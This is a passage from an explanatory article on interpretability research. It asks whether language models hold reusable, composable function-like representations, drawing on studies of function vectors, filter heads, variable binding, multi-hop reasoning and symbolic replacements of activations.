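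| Pass it to another function | filter(even, [3, 4, 6]) = [4, 6] | Find a mechanism that works with many functions and exchange the one it is using |

### Extracting a task from examples

Language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model answers "dirty". Nothing in the prompt mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task. Two studies from 2023 looked for the activations that encode the task.

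Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked with attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention component. They extracted a "function vector" for a task in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything. Run the model again, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
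3. Do this for every head over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task. The total is the function vector.

To apply the vector, they added it to the activations at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The new prompt could be a single word with no examples. Adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8% across six tasks, including giving opposites, capitals and plurals. These figures count only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%.

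Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied all the activations at the last position of one middle layer. Those activations might already depend on the word in question, so they computed them with a dummy word, such as "plum", and then copied them into a run on the real word alone. In their notation, S is the set of examples, x is the new word and T is the model:

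$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x; A(S)).$$

A(S) is the task vector, and f is the rest of the model's calculation, which no longer has access to the examples. Over 18 tasks, replacing the examples with the vector kept 80–90% of the models' normal accuracy with examples, while accuracy with neither was 10–20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as having formed if accuracy with it is close to accuracy with the examples and higher than accuracy without them.

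The vector could also override the prompt. When the prompt's examples showed the task of giving the last item of a list, but the vector came from the task of giving the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd and colleagues tested whether vectors can be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first item, copy the last item, or name the capital of the first. They built a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item, from the other three:

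last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

These are GPT-J's accuracies on four tasks of this kind:

| Task | Ten examples, no vector | Vector extracted from examples of the task | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last word, capitalised | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Last word, in French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Opposite of the last word | 25% | 2% | 7% |

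The vector arithmetic worked well for capitals and badly for French, and it can't be a general way to compose functions, because addition ignores order. Starting from 10, adding 100 and then doubling gives 220, but doubling and then adding 100 gives 120. A plain sum of the vectors for "add 100" and "double" would be the same in both cases. The list tasks avoid this problem because the only order that makes sense is to pick a country from the list and then find its capital.

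### When the same task arrives in another format

If a vector stands for "give the opposite", it should be the same whether the prompt contains an instruction, a set of examples or a multiple-choice question. The evidence on this is mixed.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took a task vector from five written examples, such as "Persimmon: orange" for the colour of a food, and inserted it while a model that accepts both text and images processed a picture alone. With this vector, the model Idefics2 answered correctly 51% of the time across six tasks. Accuracy was 18% when the written examples were put in the prompt before the picture, and 43% when pictures were used as the examples. Vectors from a written instruction worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two worked better than either.

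*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search for important heads on about 50 tasks, once with examples and once with instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and found less in common between the two. Adding the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But of the 20 most important heads for each method, only 7 were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, as we would expect if they carried different information, although adding the same vector twice sometimes did just as well.

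*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and causes, across three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common.

They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and summed those outputs to make "concept vectors". In each of the four models they tested, none of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors.

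One of their prompts mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, and then asked about "salty". Without any vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. This table lists the output whose probability rose most after they added a vector for opposites:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
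| French questions | "su", as in the French "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions seems to represent something like "answer a multiple-choice question about opposites", including the bracket before the letter. Concept vectors are closer to a function defined once and used everywhere, but they can only strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, and they had little effect on prompts with no examples.

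These findings conflict less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues copied the whole activation at one layer, which includes the contributions of every earlier component, while the other two studies each selected a small set of heads. Different sets of heads could add up to similar activations at that layer, so a whole activation might transfer between formats even if no small set of heads does. Davidson and colleagues also point out that their method could have missed a common representation. But a researcher who extracts a vector from one format and tests it only in that format has no evidence that it represents the task in general. A claim that the vector can be reused should therefore state the range of formats tested, just as a claim about outputs should state the range of inputs.

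### Separating what a program computes from how it is written

Code allows a stricter test, because a program can be run to check whether it works, and the same function can be written in many languages. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model separately represents three properties of a requested program. The properties were the function f (such as adding up the digits of a number), the programming language p, and the strategy s, which was either iteration (repeating steps in a loop) or recursion (having a function call itself).

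Their hypothesis is that some of the model's activations, Z, are approximately a sum:

$$Z(f, p, s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_P(p) + Z_S(s).$$

Z₀ is whatever all the programming tasks have in common. The other terms each depend on one property, so the term for Rust should be the same whatever the program computes. Suppose we subtract the activations for "add the digits, in Rust" from those for "multiply the digits, in Rust". Z₀ and the Rust term cancel, which leaves

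$$Z_F(\text{multiply}) - Z_F(\text{add}).$$

The difference no longer includes Rust, so adding it to the activations for "add the digits, in Haskell" should make the model write a Haskell program that multiplies digits. On the input 234, the program should return 24 instead of 9.

To run the test, the researchers needed to locate Z. As a transformer reads a prompt, each attention head stores two lists of numbers for every position, a key and a value. At later positions, the head compares another list, the query, with the stored keys to determine how much to take from each value. Each prompt had a description of the task followed by a suffix, which was a formatting instruction worded the same way every time. After the model read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked all positions after it from attending to the description. The model could still use the suffix's keys and values, which it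 had computed while the description was visible. If it still wrote a correct program, those keys and values must have contained the information about the task.

They tried this on 26 models and 310 problems (31 tasks in each of 10 languages). A program counted as correct only if it passed six tests. The best coding models kept much of their performance with the description blocked, so the researchers used the suffix keys and values as Z. They chose the three best models (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B) and added RWKV-7, which carries a running memory instead of looking back at earlier positions. Pythia-6.9B, which had little training on code, was a control.

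They then ran three tests, each harder than the one before:

- **Transport** replaces one property of a complete request. The prompt asks for a digit sum in Haskell, and the edit changes the sum to a product.
- **Installation** supplies a missing property. The prompt asks for a Haskell program without specifying what it should compute, and the edit adds the function.
- **Composition** supplies two missing properties. The prompt specifies neither the function nor the language, and the researchers add two edits that they estimated separately.

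The edits for a function came only from prompts in other languages. An edit used on Haskell, for example, was made without any Haskell prompts. Python was never the target, because the models write Python by default and would sometimes have succeeded without the edit.

In the four selected models, these edits generally worked almost as well as edits estimated in the target language, and adding a function edit to a language edit also worked. Adding function, language and strategy edits together worked much less well. Pythia showed no such effects, so the method doesn't work on every language model.

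In the main experiment, the prompts used to estimate an edit described each task in the same words as the target prompt. When the researchers varied the wording, the edits still mostly worked, but less often. Some models also don't keep the task at the suffix. The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, whose coding collapsed when it couldn't attend to the description. The edits worked well in the three transformers partly because the researchers had chosen models that keep the task at the suffix.

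Strategy is less separable from language than it would be in a simple sum. When Christensen and colleagues moved the iterative strategy from Haskell into a Java request, one Gemma model wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style, passing the digits through a chain of operations. When asked directly for iteration in Java, the model wrote a different program. They therefore suggest a correction term that depends on strategy and language together. Edits estimated one property at a time would omit this term, which may be one reason combining all three was harder.

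"Composition" here means filling in independent parts of a request. The test doesn't feed one function's output into another, as two-step recall does, so success on the test doesn't imply that a model can compute g(f(x)).

### Equal predictions from different states

Christensen and colleagues also built an artificial version of the task for which they knew the best possible predictions. Each training sequence combined one of three "functions", which set the pattern of symbols, with one of eight "languages", which determined which tokens stood for those symbols. One function, for example, mostly produced triples in which the third symbol was the sum of the first two modulo 3. Runs of blank tokens served as the suffix.

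They trained two kinds of transformer on these sequences. In the first, each layer could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, so the model had to pass information forward through the blanks. The second could attend to the whole sequence. Both came within 0.001 nats of the lowest possible prediction error (a nat is a unit of information), so their predictions were almost equally good.

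On the composition test, the first kind scored 0.99 and the second 0.09. When the prompt specified the right function and language but the researchers blocked that part, the second kind still scored only 0.08. Its probability for the right function was then about 0.33, no better than guessing among three options.

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network stores a function in a form that someone can extract and move. But the low score is evidence only about the blanks. A model that can always access the beginning doesn't need to carry the function forward, and it might store a reusable version at the earlier positions.

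### Selecting a function or containing one

When a vector makes a model give opposites, it is tempting to say that the vector is the function. But it could also be a signal that selects a function stored in the weights. A small network illustrates the difference. Let x be a whole number from 0 to 99, let z be another activation, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1000z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1000(1 - z)).$$

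The network doubles x when z is 0, because the second term is then 0, and triples x when z is 1, because the first term is then 0. Copying z = 1 from a run on 4 into a run on 10 changes the output from 20 to 30, so z can be moved and applied to a new input. But z does not contain the multiplication, since z = 1 always gives an output of 0 if we delete the second neuron. Setting z to 0.5 also gives 0 for every x, whereas an equal mixture of doubling and tripling would give 2.5x.

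In contrast, another system might compute y = w·x, where w is an activation. Setting w to 2.5 gives 2.5x, even if nobody has used that value before. The rest of the system only multiplies, and w determines which function it computes. We could reasonably say that w contains the function, although w does nothing without the rest of the system. The difference is one of degree, because even a program's full code needs a machine to run it.

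Function vectors seem closer to z. Todd and colleagues compare them to function references, which programs use to call code stored elsewhere, and describe a vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, as we would expect if later layers carry out the procedure. Code-generating models also behaved somewhat like the network with z set to 0.5. When Christensen and colleagues gradually moved Gemma-4-31B's activations from one function to another, the output switched abruptly from the first to the second, and more programs were invalid near the switch.

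Moving a vector between models could help to show whether the vector contains the function, but the existing experiments used closely related models. Luo and colleagues took vectors from a language model and inserted them into Idefics2, a model made by training that language model further on images. Accuracy was 52%, about the same as with Idefics2's own vectors. Davidson and colleagues improved several base models with instruction vectors from versions of those models that had been trained further. In each case the receiving model probably had the procedure already. The evidence would be much stronger if a vector gave a model an ability it had lacked.

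The best evidence that the moved keys and values do more than select a function the model already knows comes from invented algorithms. Christensen and colleagues made up a function called "kanex", which adds 1 to each digit before summing, so that 57 gives 6 + 8 = 14. They showed a model one kanex program in one language, took the keys and values at the prompt's suffix, and inserted them into a prompt that asked for another language and contained no example. Unlike fine-tuning, this did not change the model's weights.

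With the example blocked, the suffix kept enough information for Gemma-4-31B to write a correct program in 50 of 90 language pairs. In 42 of those 50, the transplanted activations also produced a correct program, while the prompt without them never did. In a separate test where the example and the answer were in the same language, the model copied a visible example exactly in 39 of 40 cases, but never when the example was blocked or only the transplanted activations were available, so it wasn't replaying the example in those conditions.

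A signal that only selected from a list of familiar functions could hardly specify kanex, so the activations must carry some details of the calculation. The weights presumably still supply the parts, such as going through the digits and adding. When the researchers averaged the activations over several example languages, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages, so the average had kept the digit sum but lost kanex's extra step. The other three models kept the extra step, succeeding in 28 of 30 cases.

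A third possibility is that a vector extracted from examples acts more like one blended example than a rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the model might follow the vector as it would any other example.

### Functions that take functions

Many programming languages have a filter function, which takes a test and a list and returns the items that pass. The test, or predicate, is itself a function, such as λx. "x is a fruit". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Llama-70B.

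Researchers gave the model a list followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. Certain attention heads in the middle layers attended to the item that fitted the question. The researchers copied these heads' queries from the fruit prompt into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If the queries carry the predicate "is a fruit", the model should choose the fruit in the second list, and it did so in 86% of cases. It still did so in 80% of cases when the original list contained no fruit, so the queries weren't simply carrying the answer from the first prompt.

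In each filter head, the query q represents the predicate and the key k describes an item. The head scores each item by multiplying q and k entry by entry and adding up the results, written q·k, much like w·x in the previous example. This calculation is the same whatever predicate q represents, so the predicate acts as an argument to it. The head also relies on information in the keys, because earlier layers must already have recorded that an apple is a fruit. When the researchers copied the query and also swapped the keys of two items, the model usually chose the wrong item, as this account predicts.

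The heads found using types of object also worked for people's professions (84%), the countries of landmarks (58%) and people's nationalities (50%), but not for rhymes (4%). They seem limited to meanings, unlike a programmer's filter, which accepts any predicate. Disabling 79 of them, less than 2% of all the heads, reduced accuracy on choosing an item to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads had almost no effect. Disabling the 79 selected heads hardly affected counting the matching items, so the model must have another way to count them.

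Adding two queries gave a combined predicate in 65% of cases. With the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" added together, the model chose an item that was one or the other. The formula explains why:

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k.$$

If a match scores 3 and a mismatch 0, an apple that matches only the first predicate and a bus that matches only the second each total 3, while a chair that matches neither totals 0. These totals fit "or", but an item that matched both predicates would score 6 and rank above the apple and the bus. To distinguish "or" from "as many matches as possible", a researcher would need overlapping predicates, such as "red" and "fruit".

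The order of the prompt also matters. When the question came before the list, copying the queries between prompts had almost no effect. In that order, the model could check each item as it read it and store the result with the item. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' activations so that only one item was marked as a match, and that item fitted neither the original question nor the one they had copied in. When they copied the question into the early layers, the model chose the marked item. So even for one simple task, the claim that the model reuses a general filter is true when the question follows the list but mostly false when it comes first.

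Christensen and colleagues also tested functions that take a function and return a modified version of it. For example, λf. λx. f(x)² turns "add the digits" into "add the digits and square the total". They estimated each modification from some functions, then applied it to a held-out function in a held-out language and wording. Of 160 programs per model, between 48 (Gemma-4-31B) and 111 (RWKV-7) were correct, and none of the control edits produced the intended function. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program still contained a recognisable form of the modification.

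Part of the difficulty may be where to apply the modification. Two of the four modifications were squaring the total and squaring each digit before combining them. For the digit sum of 234, the first gives 81 and the second gives 29, so an edit has to specify when to square as well as the squaring itself.

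## Where the comparison with functions in a programming language fails

The rules of the lambda calculus guarantee that double = λx. x + x works on any number, that one definition serves every call, that replacing double(3) with 3 + 3 never changes the result, and that the expression divides into parts in only one way. A network that doubles numbers correctly isn't guaranteed to have any of these properties. Some networks have some of them to some degree, and only experiments can establish which.

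### Substitution needs an encoding

In a programming language, a function can be applied to any argument of the right type by substituting the argument for the input variable. A neural network must first encode the argument as activations, so it can only take arguments that it has a way to encode. For example, an addition network with one input neuron for each number from 0 to 99 has no input neuron for 100.

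Within such limits, networks can learn to attach values to names. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, and a last line that names the variable whose value the network must give. Finding that value takes one to four steps, and the assignments not needed for it are distractions. The trained network gave the right value for more than 99.9% of new programs.

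The network learned this in three phases. At first it only guessed digits and was right 12% of the time. Then it mostly gave the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains in these programs tend to start near the top. Finally it learned to follow the chain.

Wu and colleagues traced the route with interchange interventions, using a second copy of each program with a different starting number. In most programs, the number moved from one assignment to the next in the middle layers. But if the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in the first layer. The network had kept its old shortcut and added the general method, so the single-mechanism claim is false of this network, even though its outputs are almost perfect.

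The researchers also found 10 directions in the activations that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. In this respect the network resembles a computer's memory, which keeps addresses separate from contents.

However, the test programs used the same 26 letters and the same chain lengths as the training programs. An ordinary interpreter would also run a program with a variable called "total" or a chain of ten steps. Someone who reads "the network has learned variable binding" in the programmer's sense would expect the network to run such programs too, but nothing in the experiment supports that expectation.

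### Calling one definition twice

A program can compute f(f(x)) by calling one definition of f twice. A standard transformer runs its layers once, in order, so when it is asked for the birth year of a film's director, it may identify the director only after the layers that look up birth years have run. The network may need a second copy of the birth years in later layers.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared three ways in which a network could answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Take 1,000 people with 17 relations each. Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which gives these rough storage costs:

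| Method | Entries to store | Bits | Can it answer a new question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every answer: h(Bob, mother, boss) | 289,000 | 2.9 million | No |
| Two copies of the facts: f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss) | 34,000 | 340,000 | Only if training used each fact in the same position of another two-step question |
| One copy, used twice: f(f(Bob, mother), boss) | 17,000 | 170,000 | Yes, if training included both facts |

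Earlier research found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter. Based on that figure, the amount that Johnston and colleagues' networks learned fitted two copies far better than the alternatives. When the networks wrote out the intermediate answer first, the amount was closer to what one copy would need. The figure is imprecise, since networks with the same set-up stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-step questions.

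The tests on new questions give clearer evidence. Every fact appeared in training as a one-step question. Without writing out the intermediate answer, the networks could combine facts in new ways, but they failed when a question used a fact in a position where it had never appeared in the two-step training questions. This is the pattern in the second row of the table. Probes would have missed it, because the intermediate person was no easier to read from the networks that combined facts than from those that had memorised answers.

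Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that transformers couldn't chain facts that had never been chained in training, although they could compare such facts. Fixed depth would explain the difference. Chaining two facts takes two lookups, and the second needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. Comparing two people's ages also takes two lookups, but they are independent, so both can happen in the same layers.

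If depth is the obstacle, running the same layers twice should help. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) compared a transformer with eight separate layers to one that ran four layers twice. Both learned 40,000 facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-step training question. The looped network learned to chain those 5%, but the eight-layer network never did, however long it was trained, even though the intermediate answer was readable in its activations.

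*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using a separate set of 500 entities whose facts were never chained in the network's training data. An ordinary transformer got essentially none of the two-step questions about them right, and a looped one got only 8.3%. After the first pass, the looped network's activations identified the intermediate entity with a probability of almost 1, but they pointed in a rather different direction from that entity's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as an input. Mixing the activations about equally with the embedding, without retraining, raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

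Even a shared definition isn't enough if the result of the first call has the wrong form for the second. In the lambda calculus this can't happen as long as the types match, because the 6 that double(3) returns is the same 6 that someone could have typed in. In a network, the next step may be unable to use an intermediate answer even when a researcher can decode it perfectly from the activations.

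A second copy of the facts isn't always enough either. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second. This put the copies in the right order, but the model still couldn't connect them.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models on a task where the prompt contained all the necessary facts. It gave three people's birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost this advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

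Bob's birth year has the same form as one of Wu and colleagues' programs: ann = 1987, bob = ann, and a query about bob. Their transformer had only 37.8 million parameters, but it handled four such steps because it had trained only on these programs. A transformer's fixed depth limits how many steps it can do in one pass, but two fit easily. So the failure of Allen-Zhu's models must come largely from what models learn from ordinary training text.

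More capable models do better on multi-step questions. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. We can't tell from these scores whether the models store facts twice.

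Changing a function's definition in a program changes every call to it, but a model may store the same fact in more than one place, so editing one copy can leave another unchanged. Suppose a researcher finds the fact that Bob's boss is Mary in an early layer and changes Mary to Carol. If a later layer has its own copy of the old fact, the model might answer "Carol" when asked for Bob's boss but still answer "Mary" when asked for the boss of Alice's brother, who is Bob.

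A model can avoid both problems by writing out the intermediate answer. Once it has written "Alice's brother is Bob", "Bob" enters the first layer as an ordinary input, so the early copy is available again and the name has the right form.

### Replacing a part with an idealised version

Rewriting a lambda term never changes its value, however many steps we take. For example, we can turn double(3) + 1 into (3 + 3) + 1 and then into 7. But descriptions of a network's components are usually approximations, so each time we replace a component with the function described, we can add a little error.

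Suppose a researcher explains a calculation as ten steps, and the idealised version of each step gives the right result on 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent and a single wrong step spoils the answer, the ten idealised steps together are right on

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

of inputs. Nearly one answer in ten is wrong, although every step passed its own test at 99%. To be right 99% of the time overall, each step would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

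Multiplying the individual scores assumes that the steps fail independently. If all ten failed on the same inputs, the combined score would still be 99%, and if no two ever failed on the same input, it would be 90%. The real score can also fall outside this range, because the researcher measured each step with the rest of the network intact. Once all ten are replaced, the seventh step works on the results of six approximations. It may handle those worse than the original results, or a later step may correct an earlier mistake. To find the real score, the researcher has to replace all the steps together and run the result.

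### One parse or many

The grammar of the lambda calculus gives every term exactly one structure, but no grammar determines how to divide a neural network into parts. Researchers can divide it into neurons, directions in its activations, or pieces of its weights.

Consider a layer that doubles two numbers, turning (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂). We can split its weights into two pieces whose outputs add up to the layer's output, and there is more than one way to do it:

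| Split | First piece gives | Second piece gives |
|---|---|---|
| By input | (2x₁, 0) | (0, 2x₂) |
| By sum and difference | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) |

Both splits reproduce the layer exactly, so accuracy can't decide between them.

In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces that must add up to the original weights. Each input should also need as few pieces as possible, and each piece should be as simple as possible. A follow-up method, stochastic parameter decomposition, builds the pieces from the simplest kind of matrix and learns which of them each input needs. The researchers tried both methods on small networks where they already knew what the pieces should be.

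For the doubling layer, the second criterion favours different splits for different data. On the input (3, 0), the split by input needs only its first piece, because the second gives (0, 0), while the other split needs both pieces. On (3, 3), the sum piece of the other split gives (6, 6) by itself, while the split by input needs both pieces. The method should therefore choose the split by input if one of the two numbers is usually 0, and the other split if the two numbers are usually equal.

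The claim that a layer contains two mechanisms, one for each input, is about the data as well as the weights. A researcher who thinks this is the only correct way to divide the network might expect to find the same mechanisms after the data changes, and could mistake a new division for a change in the network.

### A symbolic formula in place of the activations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the comparison partly holds. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they replaced networks' activations with a formula built from symbols, and the networks mostly behaved as before.

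The formula treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In the list "C, A", the letter C fills the role "first" and A fills the role "second". To see how numbers can record this, let A = 1 and C = 3, and let the two roles be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives

$$3\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) = (3,1).$$

The list "A, C" gives (1, 3). If we had just added the letters, both lists would give 4 and the order would be lost. In the general version, each filler f and role r is a longer list of numbers, and f ⊗ r contains every product of a number from f with a number from r:

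$$\text{activations} \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The researchers choose the fillers and roles, and a computer fits the numbers in f, r, W and b to the network's activations. The researchers then replace the activations with the formula's results and run the rest of the network.

They first tried this on four kinds of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. They then gave the language model GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the activations in all 25 layers for the whole input except the text that was the same in every prompt. The largest drop in average accuracy was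 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They could also edit one part of a structure by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. When they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, GPT-OSS rewrote the sentence as if it had read it that way. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

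This formula is fairly rigid, whereas a sufficiently flexible one could fit almost anything, as Sutter and colleagues found with alignment maps. When the researchers defined a letter's role by its neighbours, the formula had 729 roles to fit instead of 21 and still did worse. It also covered combinations left out of the fitting. For example, the researchers could fit it without any list that had C in third place and then use it on such lists. On GPT-OSS, it did much better than chance on new combinations in five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic.

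These results support the claim that networks store values in something like slots, and that later layers use them. They don't explain how the network fills the slots, which McCoy and colleagues leave to future work. The results also don't show which roles a network uses, since a formula with richer roles than the network's own would fit just as well.

Another limitation is that the main measure counts correct answers rather than agreement with the original network. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right. A replacement that also scored 76% could get entirely different ones wrong, and the two would then disagree on 48% of the syllogisms.

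In one experiment, the formula did better than the activations it replaced. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% from the formula's version of them. The researchers conclude that the network imperfectly follows a symbolic structure that the formula follows precisely. That seems plausible, but it also means the formula isn't equal to what it replaced. In the lambda calculus, a rewriting step has to preserve the answer, so a step that improved it would be a mistake.

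McCoy and colleagues also ask why networks with such orderly representations often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. They suggest that training might produce the orderly structure only for combinations that appeared in the training data. Fu and colleagues' looped network fits this, since its intermediate answers resembled embeddings less when the entity had never appeared in the middle of a chain during training.

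### Next-token prediction as proof

*On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (Tarau, 2026) connects language models to the lambda calculus more directly, through the Curry–Howard correspondence, an exact match between logic and programs. A proposition corresponds to a type, and a proof of "A implies B" corresponds to a function that turns anything of type A into something of type B. Applying the function corresponds to *modus ponens*, the rule that derives B from A and "A implies B".

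Tarau writes "the cat sits" as the formula (the → cat) → sits. Applying *modus ponens* to this formula and (the → cat) gives "sits", so predicting the next word becomes a step in a proof. The nesting preserves word order, because (p → q) → r doesn't imply (q → p) → r.

The logic alone doesn't determine the word, though. We can derive "sits" only if we assume the formula for the whole phrase. If we also assume (the → cat) → sleeps, we can derive "sleeps" just as easily, and only the trained part of the system can rank the two.

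That part is a network of Tarau's own design, the Arrow model. It keeps a list of numbers h as its state, and each word changes the state:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_t + U((V^{\top}h_t)\odot s_t)\big).$$

The list s_t belongs to the word, U and V are weights shared by all words, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and LayerNorm rescales the result. Tarau interprets each update as an application of *modus ponens*. But the update has this form whatever the weights are, including random weights before training, so the interpretation concerns the architecture. The experiments don't change this. Tarau overfitted the model to books such as *War and Peace* so that it would complete phrases from them, and reports how long training and queries took. Tarau leaves an account of transformers to future work.

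The logic also treats some phrases as equivalent that a language model has to distinguish. "Bye bye love" becomes (bye → bye) → love, which is equivalent to "love" alone because bye → bye is always true. But nothing in the Arrow model makes its state after "bye bye love" equal to its state after "love", and a good language model should continue the two differently. To claim that a trained network has learned the correspondence, a researcher would have to find phrases whose formulas are equivalent, swap the states the network reaches after them, and check that its predictions stay the same.

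## Deriving predictions that the recorded outputs do not give

Suppose a network adds pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a researcher who has recorded all 10,000 answers claims that neuron 12 stores the carry. If so, forcing the neuron to its "no carry" value should lower the answer by ten in the 4,500 sums where the units digits add to at least 10, and leave the other 5,500 unchanged. The recorded answers don't give this prediction, because a network that had memorised the sums would have produced the same answers.

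Internal claims can also support forecasts about situations further from the original tests: unfamiliar inputs, further training, and more inputs than anyone could run.

### Predicting mistakes on altered tasks

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether variables located in a model using ordinary prompts could predict its mistakes on altered ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the earlier sentence-completion task, in which the model must name the person who receives the drink. The program for that task has an intermediate variable for whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence.

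Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find the directions that store the variable.
2. Run the model on an altered prompt, such as one with names from another language.
3. Copy the variable's value from that run into runs on ordinary prompts that the model gets right.
4. Score the altered prompt by how reliably the answers change as the program predicts.

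Suppose the correct answer to the altered prompt is the second name. On the ordinary prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave the drink to", the model normally answers "Alice", but after the copy it should answer "Bob". If such copies work on many ordinary prompts, the model has probably computed the answer's position on the altered prompt, so the method predicts a correct answer. If they fail, the method predicts a mistake.

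Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods that don't require knowing the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. They chose alterations that made the model less accurate and tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence column gives the best score from several versions of that method.

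| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ordinary prompts | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? Ordinary prompts | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Same question, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam, ordinary prompts | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Same exam with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

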